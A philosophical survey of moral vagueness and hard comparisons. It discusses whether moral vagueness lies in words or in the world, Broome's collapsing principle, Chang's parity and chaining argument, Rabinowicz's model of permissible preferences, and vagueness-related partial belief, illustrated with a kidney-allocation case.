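Most philosophers think that the vagueness of "bald" or "red" lies in language, because neither people nor anything else has settled exactly where the words stop applying. Schoenfield gives the example of Kidd's Orange Red, an apple variety whose breeder could not decide what colour it was. Someone who has measured how the apple reflects light has nothing left to find out about its colour. People worry about whether an act is permissible in a way they don't worry about whether the apple is really red. Schoenfield argues that if moral realism is true, moral vagueness must lie in the moral facts themselves, meaning that it would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language, with exactly the words needed to describe reality at the most basic level.

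Schoenfield argues by elimination, so she has to rule out the view that the vagueness is in language, as well as epistemicism. A community much like ours might readily say that Darryl may look away from his daughter for 50 seconds, where we would say that he may not. If such small differences in usage give their word "permissible" a slightly different meaning from ours, a survey of usage could settle Cheryl's question about abortion, which Schoenfield thinks absurd. If the word means the same in both communities, something other than usage must keep its meaning the same.

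If a single exact property stands out enough to do this, "permissible" is not vague at all. Suppose instead that several properties stand out equally, with limits between 30 and 40 seconds for Darryl. If a change in usage could narrow that range, we could again answer moral questions by survey. If no change in usage could narrow it, the word would stay vague even in a community that agreed about every case. Schoenfield concludes that the vagueness must then be in the world, since no reform of language would remove it.

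This conclusion is conditional, and Schoenfield offers no positive defence of vague facts. She points out that someone who finds such facts incoherent can use the same argument to reject moral realism or to deny that morality is vague.

Sud replies that a moral word's vagueness can come from language even if its meaning is stable. He relies on conceptual role semantics, which holds that the reference of "wrong" depends on the inferences people draw from it, such as the inference that whoever did the act is to blame. The word refers to whichever property makes that inference most rational, regardless of which acts people call wrong, so a community that calls fewer acts wrong can still mean the same thing by the word. However, several precise properties may make the inference equally rational. Suppose that amputating a bystander's arm to save five people has the property wrong₁ but lacks a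 very similar property, wrong₂. Sud finds it incredible that blaming people for acts that are wrong₁ should be determinately more rational than blaming them for acts that are wrong₂. If it isn't, nothing settles which property "wrong" refers to.

Schoenfield had anticipated an appeal to conceptual roles. She argued that if nothing settles which property best fits the role, speakers of a perfect language would face the same indeterminacy. Sud answers with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One is to refer to the property of being an electron and the other to the property of being a quark, but nobody specifies which is which. Sentences containing these words are indeterminate, yet no one would conclude that physics is vague. Sud argues that the proper test is whether any indeterminacy remains in a language whose words all have determinate references, even if no human could speak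 it. Such a language could have separate words for wrong₁ and wrong₂, or for more basic moral properties that underlie both.

The reply shows that a steady meaning does not require vague facts, but it commits the realist to a great many exact moral properties that differ by tiny amounts. Sud accepts that any realist who locates the vagueness in language has this commitment, and concedes that it may not be attractive. The reply also has the strange consequence that a person who learned that the amputation was wrong₁ but not wrong₂ would know everything about its wrongness and still have to decide whether to operate.

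Wen defends a view that Schoenfield thought absurd, that the meaning of "permissible" shifts with usage. Wen compares this to global warming, which people contribute to without controlling. The name "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding, without anyone deciding to change it. If speakers influence a word's reference without fixing it, Cheryl could survey all their usage and still not know whether the abortion is permissible. Wen's examples of sharpenings are the usage of a philosopher who applies "permissible" to an abortion at 150 days and that of an activist who does not. This counts too many uses as sharpenings. The activist regards the philosopher's use as a moral mistake, not as an acceptable way to make a vague word precise. If every sincere opinion counted as a sharpening, every contested moral question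 would be borderline.

### What explains vague value

Moral vagueness can arise in more than one way. It can involve a single quantity. In Dougherty's example, it is permissible to save a friend rather than a few strangers, but not rather than very many, and no exact number of strangers marks the limit. Vagueness can also come from a cluster of features. Suppose a morally responsible agent is typically rational, self-governing and able to act on moral considerations. Someone with only two of these capacities may be a borderline case, even if it is clear which two they have.

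Moral words might get their vagueness from descriptive ones. On this account, it is unclear whether destroying a nineteen-week embryo is permissible because it is unclear whether the embryo is a person, and "person" is vague in the way that "red" is. Dougherty thinks this explanation needs a further step, because one word's vagueness does not pass to another unless something connects their meanings. For a believer in a religious law that forbids destroying any embryo that is a person, the law could connect them, since what is permissible would depend on how its text applies. For someone who thinks morality is whatever people would agree to in an ideal contract, the contract could do the same if it contained the word "person". A realist who thinks moral facts do not depend on any text or agreement cannot appeal to such a connection.

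A simpler explanation is that the conventions for "permissible" are incomplete. Dougherty doubts that this accounts for the whole phenomenon. Someone who learns that the conventions for "red" do not cover a reddish-orange patch can stop worrying about it, but someone who learns that the conventions for "permissible" do not cover the embryo case still has to decide what to do. All the theories that trace vagueness to unsettled meaning also imply that many sets of acts are candidates for what "permissible" refers to, and that none stands out with what Dougherty calls "a special ethical glow".

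This is a difficulty for the view that vagueness is only in words, though it is less clear that vague facts would help. If the world itself does not settle whether the embryo may be destroyed, the person deciding still has to act, and is no better off than if only the words were vague. The verdicts of ordinary judges also could not show whether the vagueness is in words or in the world, since on either account we should expect judges to hesitate over the same cases.

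### Vagueness without moral facts

Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses a practical attitude, so that calling an act wrong expresses something like disapproval of it. Since they do not start from moral facts, they need a different account of moral vagueness. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, shows that they cannot simply borrow a standard theory of vagueness. Contemporary expressivists usually say that calling a moral sentence true is just asserting it. Suppose that "the amputation is wrong" were neither true nor false. Since the sentence is not true, the amputation is not wrong. But then the sentence is false, which contradicts the assumption.

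Some philosophers give borderline sentences a degree of truth between zero and one. On the expressivist's understanding of truth, saying that "the amputation is wrong" is half true would amount to saying that the amputation is half wrong. This would conflate borderline wrongness with moderate wrongness. Lying to a friend about a birthday present, for example, might be only slightly wrong but still clearly wrong.

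According to Gamester's solution, people who think that a moral question is indeterminate think that the facts of the case, given the correct moral principles, do not warrant a verdict either way. This differs from ignorance. Suppose Batman knows that it is wrong for the Joker to press a button if and only if it is connected to explosives, but does not know whether it is connected. He cannot justify a verdict, but a further fact would settle the question. In Darryl's case, people who think that the question is indeterminate believe that no further fact would settle it.

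Gamester then proposes that an act is determinately wrong if "it is wrong" is the only stable verdict that any reasonable person could reach through moral inquiry. It is indeterminate whether the act is wrong if neither "wrong" nor "not wrong" passes this test. So if two reasonable people would settle permanently on opposite verdicts, the question is indeterminate, even if neither ever hesitated. The account therefore covers much more than borderline cases, and Gamester also intends it to apply to conflicts between incommensurable values. Its weak point is the word "reasonable", because an expressivist who sets a higher standard for reasonable inquiry will find fewer indeterminate questions. Gamester treats the choice of standard as itself a moral question.

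### Vagueness in comparisons

The two patients in the kidney case differ in many ways, and no single quantity has an unclear threshold, but comparisons can also be vague. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* repeats an example in which Alfred has 1,000 hairs spread over his head and Bert has 1,500 clustered above his ears. It seems vague which of them is balder, because the meaning of "balder" does not fix how to weigh the number of hairs against their distribution.

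Patients can be compared in the same way. Suppose A would gain eight more years of life than B from the transplant, and B has waited four years longer. Suppose also that each sharpening of "stronger candidate" treats a year of waiting as worth a fixed number of years of life, somewhere between one and three. At a rate of 1.5, B's extra wait is worth six years of life, so A is stronger. At a rate of 2.5, it is worth ten, so B is stronger. It is therefore borderline which candidate is stronger. The two are equal at a rate of 2, and giving A an extra week of life raises that rate only to about 2.005. The comparison with B therefore stays borderline, though the improved A is stronger than the original on every sharpening. The small improvement argument relies on these judgements, and they arise here even though every sharpening ranks every pair of options.

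In this example, A is determinately stronger if its gain in years of life exceeds B's by more than 12, and determinately weaker if the difference is below 4. Differences in between are borderline cases. John Broome thinks all cases of incommensurability have this structure. He first argued for this in 1997 and returned to it in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. The alternative is what Broome calls hard incommensurateness, where it is determinate that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. Incomparability and Chang's parity would both be examples.

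Broome's original argument depends on what he named the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", it runs as follows.

Suppose it is determinate that Y is not better than X, but not determinate that X is not better than Y. Then it is determinate that X is better than Y.

He intended the principle to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "heavier". He stated it in terms of what is true and false in 1997, and in terms of what is definitely so in 2022. The reasoning is that X has an advantage over Y, because Y is ruled out as the better of the two and X is not. Any advantage in goodness, however slight, should be enough to make X better.

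The collapsing principle rules out a zone of hard incommensurateness with vague edges. Suppose there were such a zone for the kidney patients, covering differences of six to ten years of life. Since "stronger candidate" is vague, there would also be a borderline zone from ten to 12 years, where it is indeterminate whether A is stronger. If A's advantage is 11 years, B is determinately not stronger, but it is not determinate that A is not stronger. By the principle, A is then determinately stronger, which contradicts the assumption that the case is borderline. The same reasoning rules out every other borderline case between ten and 12 years and, with A and B swapped, every one between four and six. Hard incommensurateness would therefore need exact edges. Broome thinks it obvious that "better" is vague, and concludes that the whole middle range is borderline, with no hard incommensurateness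 in it.

Believers in parity usually expect its boundaries to be vague. Dougherty imagines a series of less and less creative versions of Michelangelo. Eventually one of them is clearly less creative than Mozart, but there seems to be no exact point at which parity with Mozart ends. If Broome's principle is correct, this natural description is incoherent.

### Counterexamples to the collapsing principle

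Johan Gustafsson offers a counterexample to the collapsing principle. Two cavaliers are alike in every way that matters, except that the first is definitely not bald and the second is a borderline case of baldness. A good cavalier must not be bald. The second man is determinately not the better cavalier, but it is not determinately false that the first is better, so the principle implies that the first is determinately better. Yet if the second man is not bald, the two do not differ in the only respect that counts. Erik Carlson reverses the case, so that one man is definitely bald and the other borderline, and gets the same result.

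Someone might object that the borderline man must at least be balder, which would make him worse. Gustafsson replies that baldness depends on both the amount of hair and its distribution, so it can be indeterminate which man is balder. One could also accept that one man is balder but deny that it matters, if all a cavalier needs is not to be bald.

In the counterexample that persuaded Broome, Elson prefers large countries for holidays but does not care how large they are beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is determinately not a better destination than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore makes France determinately better. But on a sharpening of "large" that excludes France, the two countries are equally good, so France cannot be better on every sharpening. Broome accepts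 that this refutes the principle as a universal law, and regards the other counterexamples as less conclusive but still effective.

Broome does not give up the principle entirely. He argues that Elson's preference is contrived because, on every sharpening, all the countries that are not large are equally good. Few ordinary comparisons are like that, so the principle may hold in most of them. Elson's case also contains no hard incommensurateness, because the only countries that are determinately neither better nor worse than France are those of the same size, and they are equally good. Elson agrees with Broome that incommensurability is vagueness, and rejects only this argument for it.

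A weaker principle concludes only that X is determinately either better than Y or equally good, which avoids Elson's counterexample. It would still rule out hard incommensurateness. Carlson formulated it in 2013. Andersson and Herlitz later formulated it too and defend it, but Broome and Carlson see no reason to believe it once the original principle has failed.

Supervaluationism by itself supports neither version. Suppose that patients are unrankable on one sharpening when the difference is between 6 and 10 years of life, and on another when it is between 5 and 12. If the difference is 11 years, A is stronger on the first sharpening and unrankable against B on the second, while B is stronger on neither. This description is consistent. A believer in parity can say that A's only advantage is that nobody can rule out that A is stronger, and that this doesn't make A stronger. Chang, who denies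 that hard cases are vague, can therefore resist the argument and still accept vague edges. The collapsing principle makes Broome's conclusion attractive but does not establish it.

### A choice that goes wrong somewhere

In 2022 Broome relied more on a different consideration, which he illustrated with a story adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother or leave for Britain to join the Free French. On the first day he could travel by a fairly safe route, but he chooses to stay. On the second day only a more dangerous route is open, and he chooses to leave. Neither choice seems wrong on its own, yet he ends up taking the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

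Suppose staying is incommensurate with leaving by either route. If the incommensurateness is hard, both choices are determinately permissible, and it is difficult to say where the student went wrong. Broome once held that the student had done nothing wrong, and that only people's tendency to stick to their intentions would protect them from such outcomes. Wlodek Rabinowicz answers that the student's preferences run in a circle, which is not allowed. Broome objects that the usual case against circular preferences is that they lead to outcomes like this one, so that case cannot explain what is wrong with the preferences.

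If the incommensurateness is vagueness, Broome has an explanation. On every sharpening, the safe route is better than the dangerous one. So on every sharpening, either the safe route is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous route. It is therefore determinate that at least one of the student's two choices was impermissible, although neither choice is determinately impermissible. Vagueness also allows for degrees. The safe route is better than staying on every sharpening on which the dangerous route is, and on some others, so the case for staying is weaker on the first day than on the second. Under hard incommensurateness, the safe and dangerous routes stand in exactly the same relation to staying.

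How much this supports Broome depends on whether the student did anything wrong. If his circumstances had changed, or he had changed his mind for good reason, he may just have been unlucky. Broome himself thinks choosing the dangerous route could be a sensible way to correct a decision the student had come to regret, and he rejects Elson's suggestion that the first choice obliges the student to stay. The vagueness view gives the more natural description of the story, but someone who believes in hard incommensurateness can accept that two permissible choices sometimes together lead to a bad result.

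### Split verdicts as borderline cases

A judge who rates the amputation at 50 when 1,000 lives are at stake may be accurately reporting that it is neither clearly wrong nor clearly permissible. A judge who is forced to choose one side cannot report this. Suppose that 62 of a hundred judges say that kidney patient A is the stronger candidate and 38 say B. If the comparison is borderline, each answer is true on some sharpenings, and neither group has missed a fact that the other has noticed. More information about the patients would not make either answer determinately correct unless it moved the comparison out of the borderline range.

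Even when the comparison is vague, the two answers cannot both be right, because on every sharpening at least one of "A is stronger" and "B is stronger" is false. A supervaluationist must therefore say that one group or the other is mistaken, but that it is indeterminate which. The same is true of the two verdicts of a single judge who says A on Monday and B on Tuesday. On Broome's view, it is also indeterminate in a borderline comparison whether choosing A is permissible. If the patients were incommensurate in the hard sense, choosing either one would be determinately permissible.

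Some combinations of verdicts are still mistaken. Suppose a judge prefers B to the improved version of A, who would live a week longer, and the next day prefers the original A to B. The first verdict is true only if the exchange rate is above about 2.005, and the second only if it is below 2. No sharpening makes both true, although each comparison is borderline. On a noise model, these would be two close calls that happened to go in opposite directions. On the vagueness view, the combination is mistaken, and there may be no fact about which verdict should change.

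Vagueness explains hesitation better than it explains confident disagreement. Dougherty imagines a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. People might hesitate to call him a kitten, but they would soon agree that he is a borderline case. If moral questions were vague in the same way, well-informed judges should often agree that there is no determinate answer. Some realists, including Russ Shafer-Landau, reply that people who seem to disagree may only be failing to agree, since neither thinks the act is determinately right or determinately wrong. This reply fits judges who pick a patient only because the form requires it, but not those who would insist that the other side is wrong. On Gamester's account, even their dispute can be indeterminate, but only if both sides would keep their verdicts after reasonable inquiry.

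## The view that some options are on a par or cannot be ranked

Some philosophers accept the small improvement argument and think it is simply false that kidney patient A has the stronger claim, false that B does, and false that the two claims are exactly equal. If they are right, a judge who hesitates may have noticed something true about the patients. These philosophers disagree about whether any other comparison holds between A and B.

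### No comparison or a fourth one

Joseph Raz thinks that some options cannot be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Raz applies the small improvement argument and concludes that the two careers are incomparable. He also thinks that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Andersson and Herlitz explain that, for Raz, a marriage partly consists in the belief that time together cannot be exchanged for money. A judge might refuse to rank patients for a similar reason. But people can refuse to compare things that do have a ranking, so a refusal does not show that the things are incomparable.

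Chang agrees with Raz that the three usual relations fail in such cases, but denies that incomparability follows. On her account, two options are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that specifies how they are related ("much better") and not just how they aren't ("not better"). Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook equality, and so would have to call two equally good options incomparable. Chang thinks that people who recognise only the three usual relations overlook parity in the same way.

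*Hard Choices* explains parity in terms of the evaluative difference between two options, which can have a size and a direction. If one option is better, the difference has both. If the options are equally good, it has zero size and no direction. If they are on a par, it has a nonzero size but no direction. For example, two essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but badly developed and the other because it is solid but only repeats the lectures. They are similar in overall quality, but too different in kind to be exactly equal.

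The value gap in a noise model cannot represent such a difference, and replacing each option's value with a range of numbers does not help, as Chang proves in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005). One difficulty concerns small improvements. Suppose that an option is better than another if its whole range lies higher, and that options with overlapping ranges are on a par. If we slightly improve each of two options that are on a par, so that its new range lies wholly above its old one, then the improved version of the option whose range originally reached higher is better than the other original. But an extra week of life for either kidney patient seems to leave the comparison with the other as hard as before.

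### The chaining argument

Chang's main argument that such options are still comparable uses Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an invented and very bad sculptor. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets it out in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, since he is far more creative.
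3. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.

Applying the fourth premise repeatedly up the series shows that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, some fourth relation must. The first premise comes from the small improvement argument, and the second is hard to deny. Chang defends the fourth by asking how a tiny change to one of two very different careers, such as hang gliding and corporate law, could turn a difference in value into no difference at all, not even a difference of zero.

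The argument also applies to the kidney case. A version of patient A who would gain only a day of life from the transplant and joined the waiting list yesterday clearly has a weaker claim than B. We can then add a week of life or a week of waiting at a time until this patient matches A. If no single added week can turn a patient who is comparable with B into one who isn't, then A and B are comparable.

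Chang accepts that the fourth premise fails where a strict rule governs the comparison. Suppose that one person's well-being cannot be weighed against another's, so that an outcome is better only if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. An outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 is then incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes it better than the first, so one small change has made incomparable outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits the argument to cases in which people balance one consideration against another. In the kidney case, someone who thinks that one patient's years of life cannot be weighed against another patient's years of waiting has no reason to accept the fourth premise, and can hold that A and B are incomparable.

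The third premise can also fail, because many small steps in one respect may add a new kind of value. A lawyer whose salary rises far enough can buy more goods but also joins the upper class. For a kidney patient, enough extra weeks might mean living to see a child grow up. Chang replies that the argument needs only one series in which this doesn't happen, and thinks the series of sculptors is one.

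### Objections to the chain

The chain looks like a sorites, such as the argument that nobody with a million pounds is rich because one extra pound never makes a person rich. Chang replies that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that vagueness could enter elsewhere. Michelangelo could belong to a range of sculptors who are definitely incomparable with Mozart, and that range could have vague edges, where it is unclear whether a sculptor is incomparable with Mozart or just worse. The fourth premise would then seem compelling for the same reason as the premise about the extra pound.

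If the range has exact edges instead, some small improvement turns a comparable sculptor into an incomparable one. The fourth premise rules this out, so it directly contradicts the opposing view and makes the rest of the argument unnecessary. Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, or even to have shown that the chain is definitely a sorites. The argument about money must go wrong somewhere because everyone knows that millionaires are rich, but nobody can be as sure that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

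In *Parity and Comparability*, Henrik Andersson objects that the fourth premise, that no small difference can make comparable options incomparable, begs the question. Any difference between two options, however large, consists of small differences in single respects, so accepting the premise is close to accepting that no difference can make them incomparable.

Chang replies to both critics in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), her chapter in the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. Against Andersson, she repeats that she never applied the principle to every case, and asks readers to consider whether it holds for Mozart and Michelangelo. Against Elson, she argues that to be comparable is to be better, worse, equally good or on a par, so "comparable" cannot be vague unless one of those terms is. But on Elson's account, "worse" is vague at the edge of the range. Chang's arguments about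 vagueness concern the hard cases in the middle, so they do not refute this account. In *Values Compared* (2009), Rabinowicz defends the coherence of parity but finds the chain too much like a sorites to be convincing.

Chang also prefers parity because people seem to make hard choices rationally. When two options are equally good, it is rational to pick either. She argues in *Hard Choices* that when they are incomparable, there is no conclusion about how the reasons compare, so whoever chooses is no longer guided by reason. Raz disagrees. He thinks that if a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang answers that the comparison should already have included the want if it was relevant, and that otherwise bringing it in changes the question.

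This argument supports parity less strongly than it may seem to. Many theorists hold that an option is a rational choice as long as no alternative is better. A transplant committee that cannot rank A and B can still rule out a third patient whose claim is weaker than both, and its choice between the remaining two does not seem irrational. Chang thinks that being "not worse" does little to justify choosing an option when the options cannot be compared at all, but a defender of incomparability can reasonably deny this.

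### Settling a case by stipulation

Broome's view that hard cases are vague challenges both parity and incomparability. Chang's 2002 paper gives two arguments against it. One is that hard cases strike people differently from borderline cases. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, anyone willing to call him bald is about equally willing to call him not bald. But when a hiring committee has studied the work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, at great length, its members may feel inclined to judge that Aye is not the more talented, without feeling any matching inclination to judge that Aye is. Chang takes this as a sign that the case is not borderline.

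Verdicts on the kidney patients give this argument mixed support. Someone who names A on Monday and B on Tuesday somewhat resembles someone willing to call Herbert either bald or not bald. But participants who had to name a patient could not report that neither claim was stronger, so their reversals may come from the form of the question.

Chang puts more weight on her second argument. Jack has to put Herbert in a pile marked "bald" or "not bald". He knows everything about Herbert's hair, and nothing depends on the result. He might as well flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have nothing to argue about. Jack then has to sort the claim that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. Flipping a coin would not settle this, and if Jill sorts the claim differently, they have a real disagreement. The same goes for whether keeping a particular promise is morally better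 than making many people very happy. In the 2022 chapter, Chang calls what stays open after a stipulation "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question itself is still open, however the person who made the stipulation feels about it.

In the earlier kidney example, A would gain eight more years of life than B, and B has waited four years longer. Suppose a committee stipulates that a year of waiting counts for as much as 1.5 years of life, which makes A's claim stronger. If the case is borderline, the committee has chosen one acceptable sharpening and there is nothing more to find out. Yet a colleague who thinks waiting should count for more could still object, with arguments. A hospital might use a points formula or draw lots because the kidney must be transplanted soon. Chang would say that this settles who receives the kidney but leaves open whose claim was stronger.

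Her description of the case is convincing, but the test may detect something else, because stipulation may fail to settle moral questions in general, including vague ones. The amputation at 1,000 lives belongs to an ordinary sorites series, yet a surgeon who stipulated that "permissible" begins at exactly 1,000 would still have to decide whether operating was right. Dougherty made the same point about the nineteen-week embryo.

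Chang anticipates this reply. She argues that all existing accounts of vagueness let people resolve borderline cases arbitrarily, so anyone who makes an exception for evaluative words needs a new account. If stipulation settles nothing, she adds, calling the case vague no longer explains anything. She extends this argument to vagueness in the world, citing the philosopher Robert Williams, who thinks that people may resolve such cases "randomly and groundlessly". But someone who accepts Schoenfield's argument for vague moral facts need not agree with Williams. On Schoenfield's view, the surgeon's stipulation changes how people use a word but leaves the moral facts unsettled. Chang's test therefore counts heavily against vagueness in words, but much less against vagueness in the facts.

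### Ending up with something worse

The 2022 chapter adds an argument about sequences of choices. Someone facing a hard choice between interior design and investment banking picks design. They then get a second chance at the banking job, without its yearly bonus, and take it. They end up with a worse job than the one they first turned down. If the comparisons are vague, at least one of the two choices was a mistake, as in Broome's story of the student. Chang thinks neither choice need be a mistake, and calls the loss "normative leakage".

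Chang defends this by imagining a world in which people can always see at once which option is better, or that the two are equal. In that world, reasons would determine every aspect of life, including when to toss a coin. Hard choices leave people free to change direction, and she thinks this freedom is worth its drawbacks.

On the vagueness view, a judge who prefers B to A when A would get an extra week of life, and then prefers A to B without that week, has made a mistake, whereas on Chang's view both choices may be rational. Her view is more attractive for choosing careers than for allocating kidneys. Someone who switches careers gives up their own bonus and may gain something from having tried both. If a hospital's decisions followed the same pattern, patient A could end up with a week less of life and nobody would be better off, which is much harder to excuse.

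### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz offers a more exact model of parity. He starts from the old idea that being valuable means being something people ought to favour, so A is better than B if people ought to prefer A to B. Joshua Gert added that some preferences are permissible but not obligatory. Gert writes that two people with the same information and standards "could make different, but equally rational choices". Rabinowicz develops this idea by considering all the rankings of options that a rational person could have.

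- A is better than B if every permissible preference ranks A above B.
- A and B are equally good if reason requires indifference between them.
- A and B are on a par if it is permissible to prefer A and also permissible to prefer B.
- A and B are incomparable if it is impermissible to prefer either or to be indifferent.

A person can prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent, or have no attitude that ranks the two. At least one of these four must be permissible, and any combination may be, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between A and B, including "better", "worse" and "equally good".

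To apply the model to the kidney case, suppose that a rational person may count a year of waiting as worth anything from one to three years of life. Those who count it as worth less than two years prefer A, and those who count it as worth more prefer B, so the patients are on a par. Everyone prefers the improved A, with an extra week of life, to the original, but permissible preferences between the improved A and B still conflict. All three premises of the small improvement argument are therefore true in the model.

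On the vagueness view, these rates are sharpenings of "stronger candidate", and nothing settles whether A's claim is stronger. If the rates are instead permissible preferences, it is definitely false that A's claim is stronger, because reason does not require anyone to prefer A. Two theories can therefore assign the same rates to the same judges but disagree about whether "A is stronger" is false.

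Rabinowicz aims to show that parity is a coherent relation, and leaves open whether any options are on a par. Nothing in the model determines which preferences are permissible, so someone who believes in a sharp fact can insist that reason permits only one exchange rate, say 1.8, in which case A is better and the conflict disappears. There is also a difficulty if preferring A includes believing that A is better. Anyone who prefers one of two options on a par then has a false belief, and it is odd to call the preference rational. Rabinowicz can avoid this by treating a preference as a disposition to choose, as Gert does.

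That reading also gives incomparability a distinct meaning. Someone who is indifferent between two options picks one easily, while someone with no disposition to choose sees reasons on both sides and cannot balance them. They may still choose if they have to, but the conflict remains. Rabinowicz mentions a possible sign of this state, a willingness to trade an improved option for a rival and then trade the rival for the unimproved original. He notes that a change of preference or irrationality could produce the same trades.

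### When nobody is wrong

Suppose 62 of a hundred judges choose patient A and 38 choose B. If the patients are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, all hundred choices can be rational. The 62 may give waiting less weight than the 38 do, where both weights are permissible. A judge who chooses A on Monday and B on Tuesday may have moved from one permissible preference to another without overlooking anything on either day. The 62% then measures how common one permissible preference is. Even a unanimous vote for A would be compatible with parity, since all the judges might happen to share a preference that is not rationally required.

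If the judges are asked whose claim is stronger, every judge who names a patient is wrong, because neither claim is stronger. But either answer may express a rational choice if they are asked who should get the kidney. This distinction also explains how Jack and Jill can have a real disagreement about Mozart. If Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, Jack is wrong that Mozart is more creative, and Jill is right to deny it.

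If the patients are instead incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense, it would be a mistake to prefer either, so a rational judge who must name one does so without preferring that patient. A steady majority for A would need some other explanation, such as the order in which the patients appeared or a habit of picking the younger one.

The idea that nobody is wrong is easiest to accept when people choose for themselves. Two people can rationally choose different careers, and neither owes the other an explanation. Patient B has more to complain about, because B loses the kidney only because this judge happens to give waiting time less weight than another judge would. The judge can truthfully tell B that B's claim was not stronger, but not that it was weaker. Some people will think that a lottery would be fairer. If they are right, it would not follow that the claims can be ranked, but judges would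 be less free to act on their own preferences.

### Commitment

If two options are on a par, the reasons a person already has do not favour either. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that people can create a reason by committing to one of them. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the financial security of a legal career. That security now counts in favour of law in a way it did not before, and the person may have most reason to become a lawyer. Someone else in the same position could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher. A person's other reasons limit what commitment can do, so nobody can create a sufficient reason for murder by willing one.

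Unlike a promise, a commitment in this sense doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it the next moment. It is also optional. People can drift into an option instead, perhaps because it is the easiest or will please their parents, and Chang thinks this is rational too.

Chang supports the claim that commitment creates reasons by comparing commitment to giving a new word a meaning. Someone who commits takes for granted that commitment can create reasons, just as someone who stipulates a meaning takes for granted that stipulation can succeed. The comparison doesn't prove much by itself, because someone casting a spell also takes for granted that spells can work. Chang adds that if all reasons came from outside people, people would have no part in determining what they have most reason to do. Many philosophers would reply that choosing between well-supported options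 is freedom enough, even if the choice creates no new reason for either.

Her examples concern a person's own career, partner or hairstyle. A doctor might commit to helping those who have waited longest, and so gain a reason to choose B. But this would not make B's claim any stronger, and A could fairly ask why the doctor's will should count against them.

Commitment could still change the pattern of a judge's verdicts. A judge who has committed to waiting time may choose B every time the pair comes up, while one who drifts may choose B on some days and A on others. If the patients are on a par, the first judge is consistent because of the commitment, not because he or she has seen a ranking that the second judge missed.

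## Whether doubt about a borderline case is a degree of belief

Suppose a judge knows everything relevant about the two kidney patients and is 50% confident that A's claim is stronger. In a noise model, the 50% is a probability, so the judge thinks the value gap is as likely as not to favour A. If the comparison is vague or the patients are on a par, there is no such gap, and the 50% must mean something else.

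Philosophers call a belief held with less than full conviction a partial belief. They usually assume that rational partial beliefs obey the laws of probability. Degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation then add up to 1 (an instance of additivity), and the degree of belief that two independent claims are both true is the product of the degrees of belief in each.

### Two coins and two kinds of doubt

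MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, imagines someone about to toss two fair coins. They believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads and to degree 0.5 that the second will land tails, so they should believe to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Now suppose the first coin is a borderline case of "shiny" and the second a borderline case of "old". After a close look, the person half-believes that the first is shiny and half-believes that the second is old, and it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe the two together. Moral claims seem to behave the same way. Someone might half-believe that the amputation is permissible at 1,000 lives and half-believe that Darryl may look away from his daughter for 30 seconds. It would be strange to insist that they should doubt the conjunction much more than either claim alone.

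The philosopher Stephen Schiffer (2003) concludes in *The Things We Mean* that ordinary partial belief is subject to the laws of probability but a second kind, "vagueness-related partial belief", is not. On his rule, a person should believe a conjunction of independent borderline claims as strongly as the claim they believe least. If they believe two claims to degree 0.5 each, they should also believe the conjunction to degree 0.5, whereas the probability rule of multiplying the degrees gives 0.25. With ten such claims, Schiffer's rule still gives 0.5, while multiplying gives about 0.001.

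Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, describes further differences. As soldiers march past in order of decreasing height, an observer becomes less confident that each man is tall. It would be odd to say that the men are less *likely* to be tall, though it makes sense to say that they are less likely to be over five foot ten. Better evidence about a man's height might not help the observer decide whether he is tall.

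Wright points out that this is a problem for epistemicists. If "bald" has as exact a boundary as "has fewer than 7,000 hairs", a person judging by eye should have the same kind of doubt about both and should multiply in both cases. The sharp-fact reading of a moral verdict has the same problem. An epistemicist can reply that people who don't multiply are making a mistake. This reply is more plausible than it sounds, because epistemicists already ask people to give up the conviction that one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not.

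### Trouble with Schiffer's rules

MacFarlane finds the idea of a second kind of doubt compelling, but shows that Schiffer's rules go wrong when claims are connected. His example of two men of different heights carries over to the amputation. Suppose a judge believes to degree 0.5 that amputating is permissible at 1,000 lives, and to degree 0.4 that it is permissible at 900. Schiffer's rule for negation gives 0.5 to "not permissible at 1,000". On his rules, the judge should then believe "permissible at 900 but not at 1,000" to degree 0.4, exactly as strongly as "permissible at both". But the first combination is false on every sharpening, ordinary probability gives it zero, and no sensible judge would even partly believe it.

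The rules also have a problem when a person is unsure of the facts and the word is vague. Schiffer requires a person's belief and disbelief of both kinds to add up to 1. MacFarlane applies the principles from Schiffer's own examples to a man with an unknown number of hairs and a woman of unknown height. He gets a total of 0.97 for the claim that the man is bald and the woman is tall.

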